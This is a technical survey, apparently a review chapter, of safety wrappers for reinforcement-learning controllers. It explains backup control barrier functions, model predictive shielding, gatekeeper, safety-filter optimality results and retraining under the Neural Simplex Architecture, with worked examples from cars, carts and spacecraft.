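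For example, suppose a system has one variable *x*, which must stay between −1 and 1, and its next value is 1.1*x* + 0.1*u*, where *u* is the controller's action. Without control, any deviation from zero grows by 10% per step. If the controller is *K* = −2*x* and an error *e* is added to its action, the next value is 0.9*x* + 0.1*e*. The size of this value is at most 0.9 + 0.1|*e*|, so *x* stays within its limits whenever |*e*| is at most 1, and the tolerance *λ* is 1.

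For a linear system in a polytope, the designer similarly finds how close the controller can bring the system to each face in one step, then divides that distance by how far one unit of error moves the system towards that face. The tolerance is the smallest of these results.

This condition could supply the proof missing from Aegis. The Aegis shield for a quadcopter lets the network act as long as its command is within 0.59 of the linear formula −0.48*η* − 1.29*ω*. Showing that the linear formula tolerates errors of at least 0.59 throughout some safe set that contains the starting states would prove that the network and shield together are safe on the fitted model.

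The tolerance depends heavily on the choice of *K*. In the one-variable example, the next value stays within its limits exactly when *u* is between −11*x* − 10 and −11*x* + 10. The controller −11*x* with a tolerance of 10 therefore allows every safe action and no others. The controller −2*x* with a tolerance of 1 allows a range only a tenth as wide. But −11*x* needs a motor that can push with a strength of 11, and using the full range of safe actions would require a strength of 21.

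Under this condition, even a small class of controllers can be enough. In the same example, *K* = −2*x* ranges from 2 to −2, so no constant action is within 1 of it everywhere. But a decision tree that only checks whether *x* is positive can keep the system safe by choosing −1 if it is and +1 otherwise. More generally, if a safe controller has some tolerance, any class that can approximate it to within that tolerance also contains a safe controller. Large networks and large trees can approximate any continuous controller on a bounded set, so the difficulty with them is finding a safe controller and proving that it is safe.

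On the cart's maximal safe set, the tolerance is zero, because only one action keeps the cart safe along each curved edge. The designer can gain some tolerance by giving up part of the set. For example, the set of states from which the cart could stop with an acceleration of 0.9 instead of 1 has √0.9 times the area of the maximal set, a loss of about 5%. The linear formula −*p* − 1.06*v*, with the motor's cut-off, keeps the cart in this smaller set even if its action is off by up to 0.1 in every state. Polynomials fail only if the designer requires the whole maximal set. On the smaller set they work even without the cut-off, because some polynomial is close enough to a slightly weakened version of the linear controller with its cut-off.

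### When memory matters

So far, memory has helped only because the controllers had to be linear. If any controller is allowed and it can see the full state, safety never requires memory. Computer scientists have a simple way to show this using finite safety games, in which the controller and the environment both see the current state. The controller picks an action, and the environment then picks one of that action's possible results.

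Suppose a robot moves along five cells in a row, and cell 1 is a stairwell. At each step, the robot moves one cell left or right, or stays where it is. The floor is slippery and may then carry it one more cell to the left. A computer first marks the stairwell as lost. It then marks any cell where every action could lead to a marked cell, and repeats this until it finds no more.

Here it finds none, because a robot in cell 2 can move right and at worst slide back to cell 2. Cells 2 to 5 are therefore the maximal safe set. In cell 2, the only safe action is to move right. In cell 3, moving right and staying are both safe, and in cells 4 and 5 every action is safe.

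This list of safe actions is the *most permissive strategy*. No safe controller can use an action outside it, because that action might lead to a marked cell, from which the environment can force a failure. The list depends only on the current cell, so remembering the past would add nothing. A perfectly permissive wrapper would enforce the same list. *Controlled invariance and feedback laws* (d'Alessandro and De Santis, 2001) describes the equivalent for linear systems with flat-sided limits, a controller that gives a set of linear inequalities for each state. The actions that satisfy these inequalities are exactly the safe ones.

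Unlike staying safe, reaching a goal has no most permissive strategy. Suppose a robot outside a door can either wait or go in. It reaches the goal whether it waits ten times or a thousand times before going in. A strategy that permitted every such delay would have to permit waiting at every step, and then the robot might wait forever. A wrapper that has to guarantee progress therefore needs an arbitrary cut-off. In *PA-SaR*, a rule handed control of the rescue robots to the fallback after 40 steps without new ground.

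Memory can also matter for safety if the controller doesn't measure the whole state. Suppose the cart between the walls has a sensor for position but not for velocity. At position 0, a cart moving right at speed √2 needs full braking to the left, and a cart moving left at the same speed needs full braking to the right. A controller that uses only the current position has to give both carts the same action, so one of them will crash. A controller that also stores the previous position can determine which way the cart is moving.

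### How much information safety requires

Braking against the motion uses only the direction of the cart's velocity, which is one bit of information. *Invariance entropy* measures the least information a controller needs to keep a system inside a given set of states. Suppose the controller chooses from a list of action sequences, each *n* steps long. For every starting state in the set, the list must include a sequence that keeps the system inside the set for all *n* steps. Choosing from a list of *N* sequences takes log₂ *N* bits. The invariance entropy is the number of bits per step that the shortest such list requires as *n* grows.

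For the system with next value 1.1*x* + 0.1*u*, the minimum rate is log₂ 1.1, or about 0.14 bits per step. If two starting states receive the same actions, the distance between them grows by 10% at every step. The set has width 2, so both states can remain in it only if they are at most 2 apart after *n* steps. The starting states that one action sequence can keep in the set must therefore lie within 2/1.1ⁿ of each other, so keeping every starting state in the set takes at least 1.1ⁿ sequences.

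A very simple controller comes close to this minimum. It checks whether *x* is positive, applies −1 if it is and +1 if it isn't, and holds that input for seven steps before checking again. With *u* = −1, a system that starts at *x* = 1 stays there, and one that starts at 0 reaches −0.95 after seven steps and would pass −1 on the eighth. This controller uses one bit every seven steps, or about 0.143 bits per step, compared with the theoretical minimum of 0.138.

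A controller needs more information when deviations grow faster. If the next value is 3*x* + *u*, any single action keeps at most a third of the values between −1 and 1 within that range. The controller therefore needs at least three actions, and −2, 0 and 2 are enough. A decision tree with a constant action at each leaf needs at least three leaves. For a linear system with several variables, the minimum information in bits per time step is the sum of log₂ of the growth factors in the directions in which deviations grow.

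These minimums assume an exact model and no disturbances, so a real controller has to measure the system more often. They also include only the information the controller uses, not the work of finding the controller or proving it safe.

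## How does the fallback controller limit what the policy may do?

A wrapper lets the policy enter only states from which the fallback controller can recover. A provably safe but weak fallback controller therefore limits the policy to fewer states, even if the policy could have handled the forbidden ones on its own.

### Gentle and hard braking

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s. Stopping from speed *v* at a constant braking rate *b* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*b*). A fallback controller that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 m, and one that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m. Both stop the car in time if they take over early enough. But with the second controller, the car has to start slowing down 25 m earlier, even if the policy would have braked at 8 m/s² itself.

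Without the wrapper, the policy could cover the last 50 m in 3.75 seconds by cruising for 25 m and then braking hard. Braking gently over the same 50 m takes 5 seconds. The wrapper also restricts the policy at lower speeds. At distance *d*, it can allow a speed of at most √(2*bd*), so halving the braking rate *b* lowers the speed limit by 29% at every distance.

### Extending a small safe set by simulation

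Stopping distance has a simple formula, but for most machines nobody can write down the states from which a fallback controller recovers. A wrapper can instead simulate the fallback controller from a given state to check whether it recovers. In *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021) explain why this works, using a theorem they credit to earlier work by Gurriet and colleagues.

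Let *C* be the set of states that satisfy the constraints, and let *S*₀ be a small set inside *C* that the system never leaves under the fallback controller. For a given time *T*, the set *S*_T contains every state from which the fallback controller keeps the system in *C* for *T* seconds and has it in *S*₀ at the end. According to the theorem, *S*_T contains *S*₀ and is also a controlled invariant set.

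To prove this, we run the fallback controller from any state in *S*_T. The run satisfies the constraints for *T* seconds, is then in *S*₀, and stays there forever. From any later point in the run, the next *T* seconds also satisfy the constraints and end in *S*₀, so the state at that point is also in *S*_T. The run therefore never leaves *S*_T. A run that starts in *S*₀ stays in *S*₀, so *S*_T contains *S*₀.

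The designer only has to prove something about *S*₀ in advance, because the simulation checks other states while the machine is running. With *T* = 0, *S*_T is *S*₀, and a longer *T* can only add states. For the car, *S*₀ can be every state in which the car stands still short of the obstacle. With hard braking, a *T* of 2 seconds covers speeds up to 16 m/s, and 2.5 seconds covers 20 m/s. Gentle braking needs 5 seconds to cover 20 m/s. But if the car is going 20 m/s and the obstacle is 40 m away, the gentle controller can't stop it in time at any value of *T*, because a longer simulation doesn't make the car brake harder.

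Chen and colleagues compared sets of this kind with close approximations of the maximal safe set. In one test, a simulated car had to stay within 1.8 m of the centre of its lane and within 60° of the lane's direction. The fallback controller was linear, with its commands capped at the car's limits. Its safe set was smaller than the maximal one when it steered back to the centre at a fixed speed, but almost identical when it steered more aggressively and braked to a stop.

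The result was similar for two aircraft on a possible collision course. The fallback rule always turned at the full rate, in a direction that depended only on which side the other aircraft was on. Assuming the other aircraft flew straight on, this rule could recover from almost every state that any controller could. In both tests, a very simple controller could recover from nearly every recoverable state, but only after the designers chose it for that purpose.

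For the first lane-keeping controller, a degree-four polynomial certificate covered less than the simulation did. Simulation also works for larger systems. Chen and colleagues put the practical limit at four or five state variables for computing the maximal safe set and at eight to ten for polynomial certificates. Their simulation-based wrapper took about 33 milliseconds per step on a 16-variable quadrotor model.

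### Three ways to use the simulation

*Backup control barrier functions* correct the policy's action gradually. At each step, the wrapper simulates the fallback controller from the current state and records the margin to each constraint along the way and how far inside *S*₀ the run ends. It works out how changing the current action would affect each margin, then looks for the action closest to the policy's for which no margin shrinks faster than a chosen rate, usually a fixed fraction of the margin per second. The fallback controller determines these limits, but the machine usually executes an action different from both the fallback controller's and the policy's.

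For the car with the hard-braking fallback, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the stopping distance. Suppose the wrapper lets the margin shrink by at most 100% of its current value per second, and the car is traveling at 20 m/s. At 45 m from the obstacle, the margin is 20 m, so the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 35 m, the margin is 10 m and the car has to brake at 4 m/s² or more. At 25 m, the margin is zero and it has to brake at 8 m/s². If the policy would otherwise cruise until the last moment, the wrapper therefore starts slowing the car well before it reaches the edge of the safe set. A higher permitted rate makes the wrapper act later and more abruptly.

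This method has a constraint for every moment of the simulated run, so in practice the wrapper checks only a sample of them. *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints* (Cohen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used 42 constraints for the cart between two walls. With a simple choice of permitted rate, some states inside the safe set had no action that satisfied all 42. The paper solved this by letting the optimizer adjust the rate as well.

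The version by Chen and colleagues avoids the problem along the simulated path by tracking each prediction at a fixed clock time rather than a fixed number of seconds ahead. Taking the fallback controller's action then leaves those predictions unchanged, so this action is always available.

*Model predictive shielding* switches between the policy and the fallback controller instead of correcting the policy's action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) describes how the wrapper chooses between them. It predicts the state that the policy's action would lead to and simulates the fallback controller from there. If the simulation reaches the known safe set within a fixed number of steps without breaking a constraint, the wrapper applies the policy's action. Otherwise, it uses the fallback controller.

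The fallback controller can have two parts. In *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019), a recovery policy brings the system close to an equilibrium, and a linear controller then keeps it there indefinitely. The linear controller only has to work near the equilibrium.

Each decision needs only one simulated run, but the total computation can still be large. Goodall and Belardinelli's wrapper makes a similar check with uncertainty estimates, and when it ran at every step, the checks took up most of the training time.

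*Gatekeeper* also switches, but it tests more than one switching time. It simulates several seconds of the policy followed by the fallback controller, and looks for the longest stretch of policy control after which the fallback controller can still recover. It intervenes only if no such stretch exists.

This can make up for a weak fallback controller. Suppose the car has the gentle fallback and a policy that reliably brakes at 8 m/s² from 25 m away. Model predictive shielding takes over about 50 m from the obstacle, because the gentle controller could not stop the car in time if it started later. Gatekeeper can simulate the policy until the car stops, after which the fallback controller only has to keep it stopped. If Gatekeeper simulates at least 3.75 seconds ahead, it never intervenes.

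In effect, the policy performs the first part of the recovery. But the fallback controller cannot rescue the car between 50 m and the obstacle, so safety there depends on the policy behaving as the simulation predicted. With the other two wrappers and an accurate model, the fallback controller can take over at every step.

### The three wrappers compared

Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, proved that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where model predictive shielding does. This is because model predictive shielding tests a single switching time, one step ahead, and gatekeeper's search includes that time. They also showed that gatekeeper accepts the policy's action in every state where a backup control barrier function leaves it unchanged, except possibly on the boundary of that set of states.

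In each of two simulated tasks, they then ran all three wrappers with the same policy and the same fallback controller. In the first task, a robot had to get through a narrow hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway repeatedly swept through it at twice the robot's top speed. The fallback controller drove the robot into a pocket in the side wall. In the second, a car drove along a clear motorway lane. Its fallback controller moved the car to an empty lane farther over, which meant crossing a lane where another vehicle was moving.

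| Wrapper | Policy unchanged, hallway | Time per step, hallway | Policy unchanged, motorway | Time per step, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup control barrier function | 28.8% | 10.33 ms | 60.8% | 27.90 ms |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | 1.31 ms | 67.5% | 2.64 ms |
| Gatekeeper | 87.5% | 10.86 ms | 100% | 3.63 ms |
| Gatekeeper, parallel simulations | 87.5% | 1.30 ms | 100% | 2.97 ms |

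Only gatekeeper got the robot through the hallway. The robot waited in the pocket for the obstacle to pass and then left, because gatekeeper had found that a later retreat would still work. The other two wrappers kept sending the robot back to the pocket. On the motorway, all three completed the task, but the other two triggered unnecessary lane changes because the fallback manoeuvre was in danger of being blocked, even though driving straight on was safe. Kim and colleagues call this problem "safety evaluation on backup".

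A tiny correction counts the same as a complete takeover in the percentages, which makes the backup control barrier function look somewhat worse than it is. The averages come from only five trials per task, and one of the paper's authors helped to develop gatekeeper. Both tasks suit gatekeeper well, since the policy is predictable and the fallback manoeuvre is awkward. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that gatekeeper behaves almost like model predictive shielding if it doesn't look far enough ahead, and that a poor fallback controller limits all three methods.

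### A second controller for the journey back

The fallback controller in these wrappers must keep the system in *S*₀ and also bring it there from farther away. The proof for *S*₀ usually requires a controller that stays within the motor's limits throughout the set, which rules out large weights, but bringing the system back may require them.

van Wijk, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizations of Backup Control Barrier Functions*, give the two jobs to different controllers. A verified controller acts inside *S*₀, another acts outside it, and a smooth transition joins them. The theorem still applies, because the combined controller never leaves *S*₀. The outer controller needs no proof of its own. If it is badly chosen, the simulations fail and the safe set shrinks, at worst to *S*₀.

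For the cart between two walls, the fallback used a linear controller inside *S*₀ and another outside it, with the same formula but weights 30 times as large and output cut off at the motor's limits. With the same two-second simulation, the safe set became significantly larger. Both controllers are linear apart from the cut-off, so enlarging the safe set did not require a richer class of controller.

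Van Wijk and colleagues also simulated a quadrotor landing between two walls, with a policy that ignored the walls. The wrapper stopped the quadrotor well short of the landing point when one fallback controller did both jobs. The quadrotor got much closer with a separate outer controller, and it reached the landing point when the wrapper could also adjust that controller's six weights in flight, always in the direction that made the simulated run end deeper inside *S*₀. All three versions kept the quadrotor safe.

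### A larger starting set

Another approach is to compute a larger starting set in advance. Chun, Mousavi and colleagues (2026), in *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability*, start with a small *S*₀ and search for a larger set around it, together with a polynomial controller that brings every state in the larger set to *S*₀ within a fixed time. This controller must respect the motor's limits and keep the system inside the larger set on the way. The original fallback controller takes over once the system is in *S*₀. The larger set is then invariant too, and the wrapper can use it as its new starting set.

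The search uses the same sums of squares as the certificates of Zhu and colleagues. Here the set and the controller are both unknown, which makes the problem non-convex, so the algorithm alternates between two steps. It first improves the controller and the set's size while keeping the set's shape fixed, then improves the shape while keeping the controller fixed. The set never shrinks from one round to the next, but the final set may not be the largest possible.

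Chun and colleagues tested this on a vehicle that must not cross a line and on a quadcopter model with four state variables. In both tests, the final safe set was noticeably larger and the policy stayed in control longer, though only slightly longer for the quadcopter.

In the vehicle test, the original fallback controller was already as good as possible, because it always pushed away from the line at full strength. The limit came from the two-second simulation. Even a vehicle standing still at the line needs 2.5 seconds of full reverse to reach the original *S*₀, so the wrapper excluded that safe state. A longer simulation would have added it too, so the larger starting set in this example saves computing time during operation but doesn't make up for a weak controller.

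### Several fallback controllers

A designer can also combine fallback controllers that recover from different states. Suppose the car with gentle brakes can also avoid the obstacle by changing lanes, which takes 30 m at 20 m/s. When the next lane is free, the wrapper can let the policy continue until the car is 30 m from the obstacle instead of 50 m. The union of the controllers' safe sets is still a controlled invariant set, as in the branching programs of Zhu and colleagues. A switching wrapper can simulate each fallback controller in turn and accept the policy's action if any of them recovers.

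Wrappers that correct the action need more care, because an action that satisfies the constraints of one fallback controller may violate those of another. *SafeSpace* (Ong, van Wijk and colleagues, 2026) adds to the optimization a variable that relaxes the constraints of every fallback controller except the one with the largest margin. The resulting wrapper avoids abrupt switches, provided that wherever safe sets overlap, some action satisfies all their constraints.

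In a simulation, a satellite had to keep its heat shield within 80° of a fixed direction. Each of five fallback controllers turned the satellite to a different orientation. The satellite could follow a path around the border of the permitted region with all five controllers, but not with only one.

In a second simulation, a spacecraft with very weak thrusters orbited the asteroid Bennu between an inner debris field and an outer limit. Ong and colleagues compared one and four fallback controllers, with and without extending their safe sets by simulation. A single small safe set kept the spacecraft away from its desired elliptical orbit. Combining four small sets brought it closer, and extending a single set by simulation brought it closer still. Only using both methods together let it follow the desired orbit for a significant part of the mission.

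### Planning a useful recovery

A larger safe set reduces the number of interventions but doesn't improve what happens during them. A fallback controller that simply stops may leave a vehicle in front of an obstacle while the policy keeps directing it into the obstacle. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) replace the stop with a short plan.

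When the policy proposes an unsafe action, a planner searches for the sequence of five actions that earns the most reward. It includes the network's estimate of later reward, to avoid plans that lead to low reward after the fifth action. The ordinary fallback controller must be able to recover from every state along the plan. The vehicle executes the plan's first action, and the fallback controller acts only if the planner finds no plan. The safe set stays the same size because the fallback controller still determines which states are recoverable, but it no longer decides how the vehicle behaves inside that set.

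Banerjee and colleagues define *recovery regret* as the expected reward lost by taking the wrapper's recovery action instead of the best possible one. They prove that, for an ideal planner with unlimited samples, this loss is at most proportional to γⁿ, where *n* is the number of planned steps and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much value a reward loses with each step of delay. The bound shrinks exponentially as *n* grows, but this can be slow. With a typical γ of 0.99, planning five steps reduces it by only 5%.

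The effect was larger in experiments on eight simulated tasks with moving obstacles, where the planning wrapper intervened an average of 21 times per run, compared with 90 for ordinary model predictive shielding. (The paper's text gives 25 and 124, which don't match its results table.) Planning also raised the average reward from 7.3 to 11.9. Interventions fell most in a task where a vehicle had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. The ordinary wrapper kept pushing the vehicle back from the first opening, intervening 240 times per run, with a reward of −0.9. The planning wrapper intervened 24 times per run, with a reward of 13.0. On a simpler task with one rotating wall, the rewards were equal.

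Five further tasks had no moving obstacles, and neither wrapper needed to intervene in the trained policies. On these tasks, the researchers also tested Anderson and colleagues' method, which uses a piecewise-linear fallback controller. It earned less reward than the planning wrapper on all five tasks and less than ordinary model predictive shielding on four. The methods also train their networks differently, so the piecewise-linear controller may not be the reason for the lower reward.

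Training also affects the comparison between the two shielding methods. The networks trained with the planner learned from its recoveries, while those trained with the ordinary wrapper mostly learned from being stopped. Some of the improvement therefore comes from a better policy rather than better recoveries, and the experiments don't separate the two. The planner is also slow, taking an average of 0.4 seconds for each step on which it intervened. A car at 20 m/s covers 8 m in that time. Banerjee and colleagues expect a large speed-up from replacing their unoptimized Python code and using several processor cores.

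## When does a wrapper cost no task performance?

A wrapper doesn't reduce task performance in the long run if it blocks only actions that leave the maximal safe set and the policy trains with the wrapper in place. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this, countering a common belief that wrappers hold back learning. The proof compares the wrapped policy with the best policy that never fails, so requiring safety can still reduce performance. If the fastest route to a goal crosses an unsafe area, every safe policy must take a slower one, with or without a wrapper.

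### The theorem

In a *safety-critical Markov decision process*, the goal is to maximize expected total reward, discounted by γ, using only policies with zero probability of ever entering the unsafe set. An action is safe in a state if every state it could lead to is in the maximal safe set.

A *perfect filter* is a perfectly permissive wrapper that outputs only safe actions and leaves every safe action unchanged. The *filtered process* is the same task with this filter built into the machine, so the policy can propose any action, but the filter's output determines the reward and the next state.

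For example, in cell 3 of the slippery corridor with the stairwell, a perfect filter lets the robot stay or move right, and replaces a move left with one of those actions. In cell 2, only moving right is safe, so the filter replaces every other proposed action with a move right.

The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safe learning.** The system never leaves the maximal safe set during training, whatever the policy proposes.
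2. **Convergence.** A learning algorithm that converges on ordinary tasks also converges on the filtered process.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return in the filtered process is within ε of the best possible, the policy is also within ε of the best safe policy when it runs through the same filter.

Learning is safe by the definition of the filter. It converges because the filtered process is an ordinary task with fixed rules and bounded rewards.

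To prove optimality, let *V*(*s*) be the highest expected total reward from state *s* in the filtered process, and let φ(*s*, *a*) be the filter's output when the policy proposes *a*. Then

*V*(*s*) = max over all actions *a* of [*r*(*s*, φ(*s*, *a*)) + γ × expected *V*(next state)]

where *r* is the reward. As *a* runs through all possible actions, φ(*s*, *a*) runs through exactly the safe ones. The maximum is therefore the same as the maximum over safe actions alone, and the equation becomes the one for the best safe policy. It has only one bounded solution. If two solutions differed by at most *D*, their right-hand sides would differ by at most γ*D*, so the largest difference could not exceed γ times itself and must be zero.

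There is also a shorter argument that the filter doesn't lower the best performance a safe policy can achieve. No policy behind the filter can outperform the best safe policy, because only safe actions reach the machine. The best safe policy can itself run behind the filter, which never changes that policy's actions.

The theorem assumes that every run starts in the maximal safe set and that the rewards, the dynamics and the filter stay fixed. The learning algorithm also has to explore enough for its usual convergence proof to apply. Such proofs exist for simple methods that store a value for every state and action, but generally not for deep networks. The theorem doesn't cover how long training takes.

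### Tests with approximate filters

Oh and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated two-wheeled robot from Safety Gymnasium, a public set of benchmark tasks. In the Goal task, the robot must drive to a target without touching four pillars or the surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall. The researchers ran each method with five random seeds and compared the methods after 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle.

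A perfect filter is infeasible for these tasks, which have 72 and 40 sensor readings, so the researchers used two approximations. Both relied on a neural fallback controller trained for two million steps. One filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller, and accepted the action if the robot safely slowed almost to a stop. The other used a network's estimate of safety instead of a simulation.

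The robot never broke a safety limit with the simulating filter. It sometimes did with the estimating filter, but less often than with either of two unfiltered methods: plain SAC, which ended each run at the first violation, and constrained policy optimization (CPO), which limits the expected cost of violations.

On Goal, policies trained with SAC behind either filter earned about as much reward as plain SAC. On Circle, the policy behind the simulating filter learned faster than the others and earned significantly more, probably because trying to go fast near a wall causes many crashes and the filter kept the policy from wasting training on them. CPO earned less on both tasks in the same number of steps.

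These results show that an imperfect filter can be good enough, but they don't test the theorem exactly. Nobody knows the best safe return on these tasks, so matching plain SAC is a weaker result than matching the best safe policy. The violation counts also leave out any violations during the fallback controller's training, which was 13 to 20 times as long as the policy's.

### What a smaller safe set costs

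A wrapper with a linear fallback controller often enforces a set *S* that is smaller than the maximal safe set. Oh and colleagues warn that an overly restrictive set may hurt performance. They don't derive the loss, but it can be inferred from their proof by replacing the maximal safe set with *S* throughout. The basic wrapper outputs only actions that keep the system in *S* and leaves all such actions unchanged, so a policy trained with it can approach the best return of any policy that never leaves *S*.

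The long-run loss is the difference in performance between the best safe policy and the best policy confined to *S*. For the car with the gentle fallback controller, this is the extra 1.25 seconds over the last 50 m, which further training behind the wrapper cannot recover. But if the car turns off 60 m before the obstacle, the best safe policy never has to leave *S*, so the gentle fallback controller causes no long-run loss.

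This result doesn't depend on how well the fallback controller performs the task. The wrapper can replace a blocked action with any action that keeps the system in *S*, however bad for the task, because a trained policy can avoid the replacement by proposing a better safe action. This gives strong theoretical support to linear fallback controllers. For the cart between two walls, the formula −*p* − *v* with the motor's cut-off keeps the cart safe from every state in the maximal safe set. Apart from small corrections for discrete time steps, a wrapper built on this formula would not reduce long-run task performance, even if the formula were useless for the cart's task.

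Aegis instead allows actions within a fixed distance of the linear controller's. By the same argument, training behind Aegis would at most produce the best policy that stays within that distance, which could perform much worse than the best safe policy.

### Wrapping a finished policy

The theorem doesn't cover a policy trained without its wrapper. Zhu et al. and Shi et al. both wrapped networks that were already trained, so the large slowdown measured with Aegis doesn't contradict the theorem.

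Suppose a robot can reach its goal in 10 steps through an unsafe patch or in 14 steps around it. A policy trained without a wrapper or a penalty for entering the patch heads straight for the goal. If a wrapper is then added, it stops the robot at the edge of the patch, the policy proposes the same step again, and the robot never arrives. If the policy had trained with the wrapper, the direct route would never have reached the goal, and the policy could have learned the detour. Oh and colleagues cite earlier studies in which repeated overrides made a system oscillate, called *chattering*.

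Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAITH* that a wrapper choosing the safe action closest to the proposed one minimizes the change at the current step but ignores how that change affects later reward. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) warns that frequent or large corrections can take the system far from its intended behaviour.

*Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies* (2026) gives an upper limit on the loss. Suppose the wrapper changes the policy's action probabilities by at most δ in every state, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. The expected total reward then falls by at most

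√2 × γ × *A* × √δ / (1 − γ)²

where *A* is the most that any single action can gain or lose compared with the policy's usual choice. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 14,000 × *A*√δ, so it is informative only for tiny changes. It says nothing about a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state, because the divergence becomes infinite as soon as the wrapper changes an action.

*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a wrapper that also accounts for later corrections, using a learned estimate of their cost. It can find a safe action wherever the ordinary wrapper can, but its performance bounds may loosen as runs get longer.

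### Training a spacecraft to dock

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) made the most extensive comparison of training with and without a wrapper. They trained 880 policies, with ten random seeds per configuration. In their main task, a spacecraft starts 100 to 150 m from another and has to come within 20 m of it at no more than 0.2 m/s. The wrapper enforces a speed limit that falls as the spacecraft gets closer.

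The experiments covered four wrappers on two-dimensional and three-dimensional versions of the task. The table averages seven of these eight combinations for policies trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common learning method. Each policy flew 100 test runs with the wrapper and 100 without.

| Training | Docked with wrapper | Docked without wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| No wrapper | 50% | 30% |
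| No wrapper, penalty for violations | 80% | 80% |
| Wrapper | 78% | 45% |
| Wrapper, penalty for interventions | 89% | 81% |
| Wrapper, learning from corrected actions | 1% | 0% |

Without penalties, training behind the wrapper raised the docking rate from 50% to 78% and helped in all seven combinations. With penalties, the difference was smaller, 80% against 89%. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that a well-designed reward usually matters more than a wrapper during training. Few policies trained with SAC learned to dock, possibly because the designers had chosen the reward values for PPO.

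Policies trained behind a wrapper without a penalty often came to depend on it, and their docking rate fell from 78% to 45% when the researchers removed it. In cell 2 of the corridor, for example, a policy that proposes moving left gets the same reward as one that proposes moving right, because the filter corrects it. Without the filter, that policy would send the robot into the stairwell. The theorem therefore requires the same filter during training and use.

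In the eighth combination, the wrapper intervened at nearly every step. Policies trained with a penalty instead of the wrapper docked in 80% of runs on their own, but in only 3% with the wrapper. Policies trained behind the wrapper also docked in 3%. Three groups trained in different ways had exactly the same average return, so the wrapper was evidently flying the spacecraft by itself. Training a policy behind a wrapper can't help if the wrapper determines every action.

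The table's last row concerns which action a policy should learn from after an intervention. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends training the network that estimates future reward on the action the machine executed. In the filtered process of Oh and colleagues, the policy learns from the action it proposed, and the correction counts as part of the machine's response. With PPO, learning from corrected actions failed almost completely on the docking task and did worst on a pendulum. With SAC, it did as well as the other methods on the pendulum, so the right choice seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

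When Haroon and colleagues removed the wrapper, the intervals between actions shortened, and a measure of how far the system strayed from its target doubled on the cart-pole and tripled on the quadrotor. But they removed the penalty for interventions at the same time, so their test can't separate the effects of the two changes.

### Why learning can stall

A wrapper can hide the information a policy needs to improve. For example, a system with state *x* and action *u* might have the next state 1.1*x* + 0.1*u*, with *x* limited to between −1 and 1. At *x* = 1, every action above −1 is unsafe, and a wrapper that picks the closest safe action changes 0, 5 and 10 all to −1. If the best action is −3, a policy that proposes 5 gets no signal to go lower, because proposing 4 or 6 has the same result.

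Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this *action aliasing*. They compared training with such a wrapper as part of the environment, as in the theorem, and as the last layer of the policy, where the training algorithm calculates how each correction changes with the proposal. They proved that the best achievable return is the same either way, but aliasing affects learning differently in the two cases.

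If the wrapper is part of the environment, a perfect estimate of future reward would be flat across the aliased actions, but in practice errors in the estimate can leave a slope that lets learning continue. If the wrapper is the policy's last layer, the calculated response is always zero in the blocked direction. In tests on four tasks, using a learning method with deterministic policies, several runs of the last-layer version failed to converge, while the environment version did not have this problem.

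The usual remedy is a penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction. In the example, proposing 5 then incurs a larger penalty than proposing 4, so the policy learns to propose lower values. The penalty doesn't reduce the best achievable return, because the best safe policy never needs correcting. However, a policy that adds random noise to its actions may have to stay away from the boundary to avoid penalties. In tests with a noisy policy, the penalty helped considerably on a pendulum and a quadrotor and slightly on a building's energy system. It slightly reduced performance on a navigation task, possibly because the best route passes close to obstacles.

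### Retraining the network on its mistakes

A finished network can also learn from its wrapper during use. In early Simplex systems, the fallback controller stayed in charge after an intervention until someone manually re-enabled the advanced controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, use that time to retrain the network:

1. When the network proposes an action from which the fallback controller might not recover, the fallback controller takes over.
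2. At each step, the network still proposes an action. A simulator predicts its result without applying it to the machine.
3. The algorithm stores the proposal, the predicted state and a reward, which is a large penalty if the action is unrecoverable. It updates the network from these samples and older ones.
4. The network regains control once the system is far enough from the switching boundary, or once a simulation shows that the network won't trigger another switch soon.

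The researchers tested this on a simulated rover that drives to a target among 12 obstacles. Its fallback controller brakes to a stop, turns to a random safe heading and drives on. The fallback controller took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, for a total of 70,974 steps, and each step produced one update. The researchers then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting positions and compared it with versions that had received only additional ordinary training.

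| Network | Reached target | Proposed an unrecoverable action | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| After initial training | 865 | 100 | 35 |
| After 71,000 retraining updates | 970 | 8 | 22 |
| After 71,000 more ordinary updates | 668 | 108 | 224 |
| After 3 million more ordinary updates | 879 | 78 | 43 |

Retraining worked better than ordinary training with more than 40 times as many updates, probably because it concentrated on states near the switching boundary. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the test doesn't show how well the improvement carries over to a new course.

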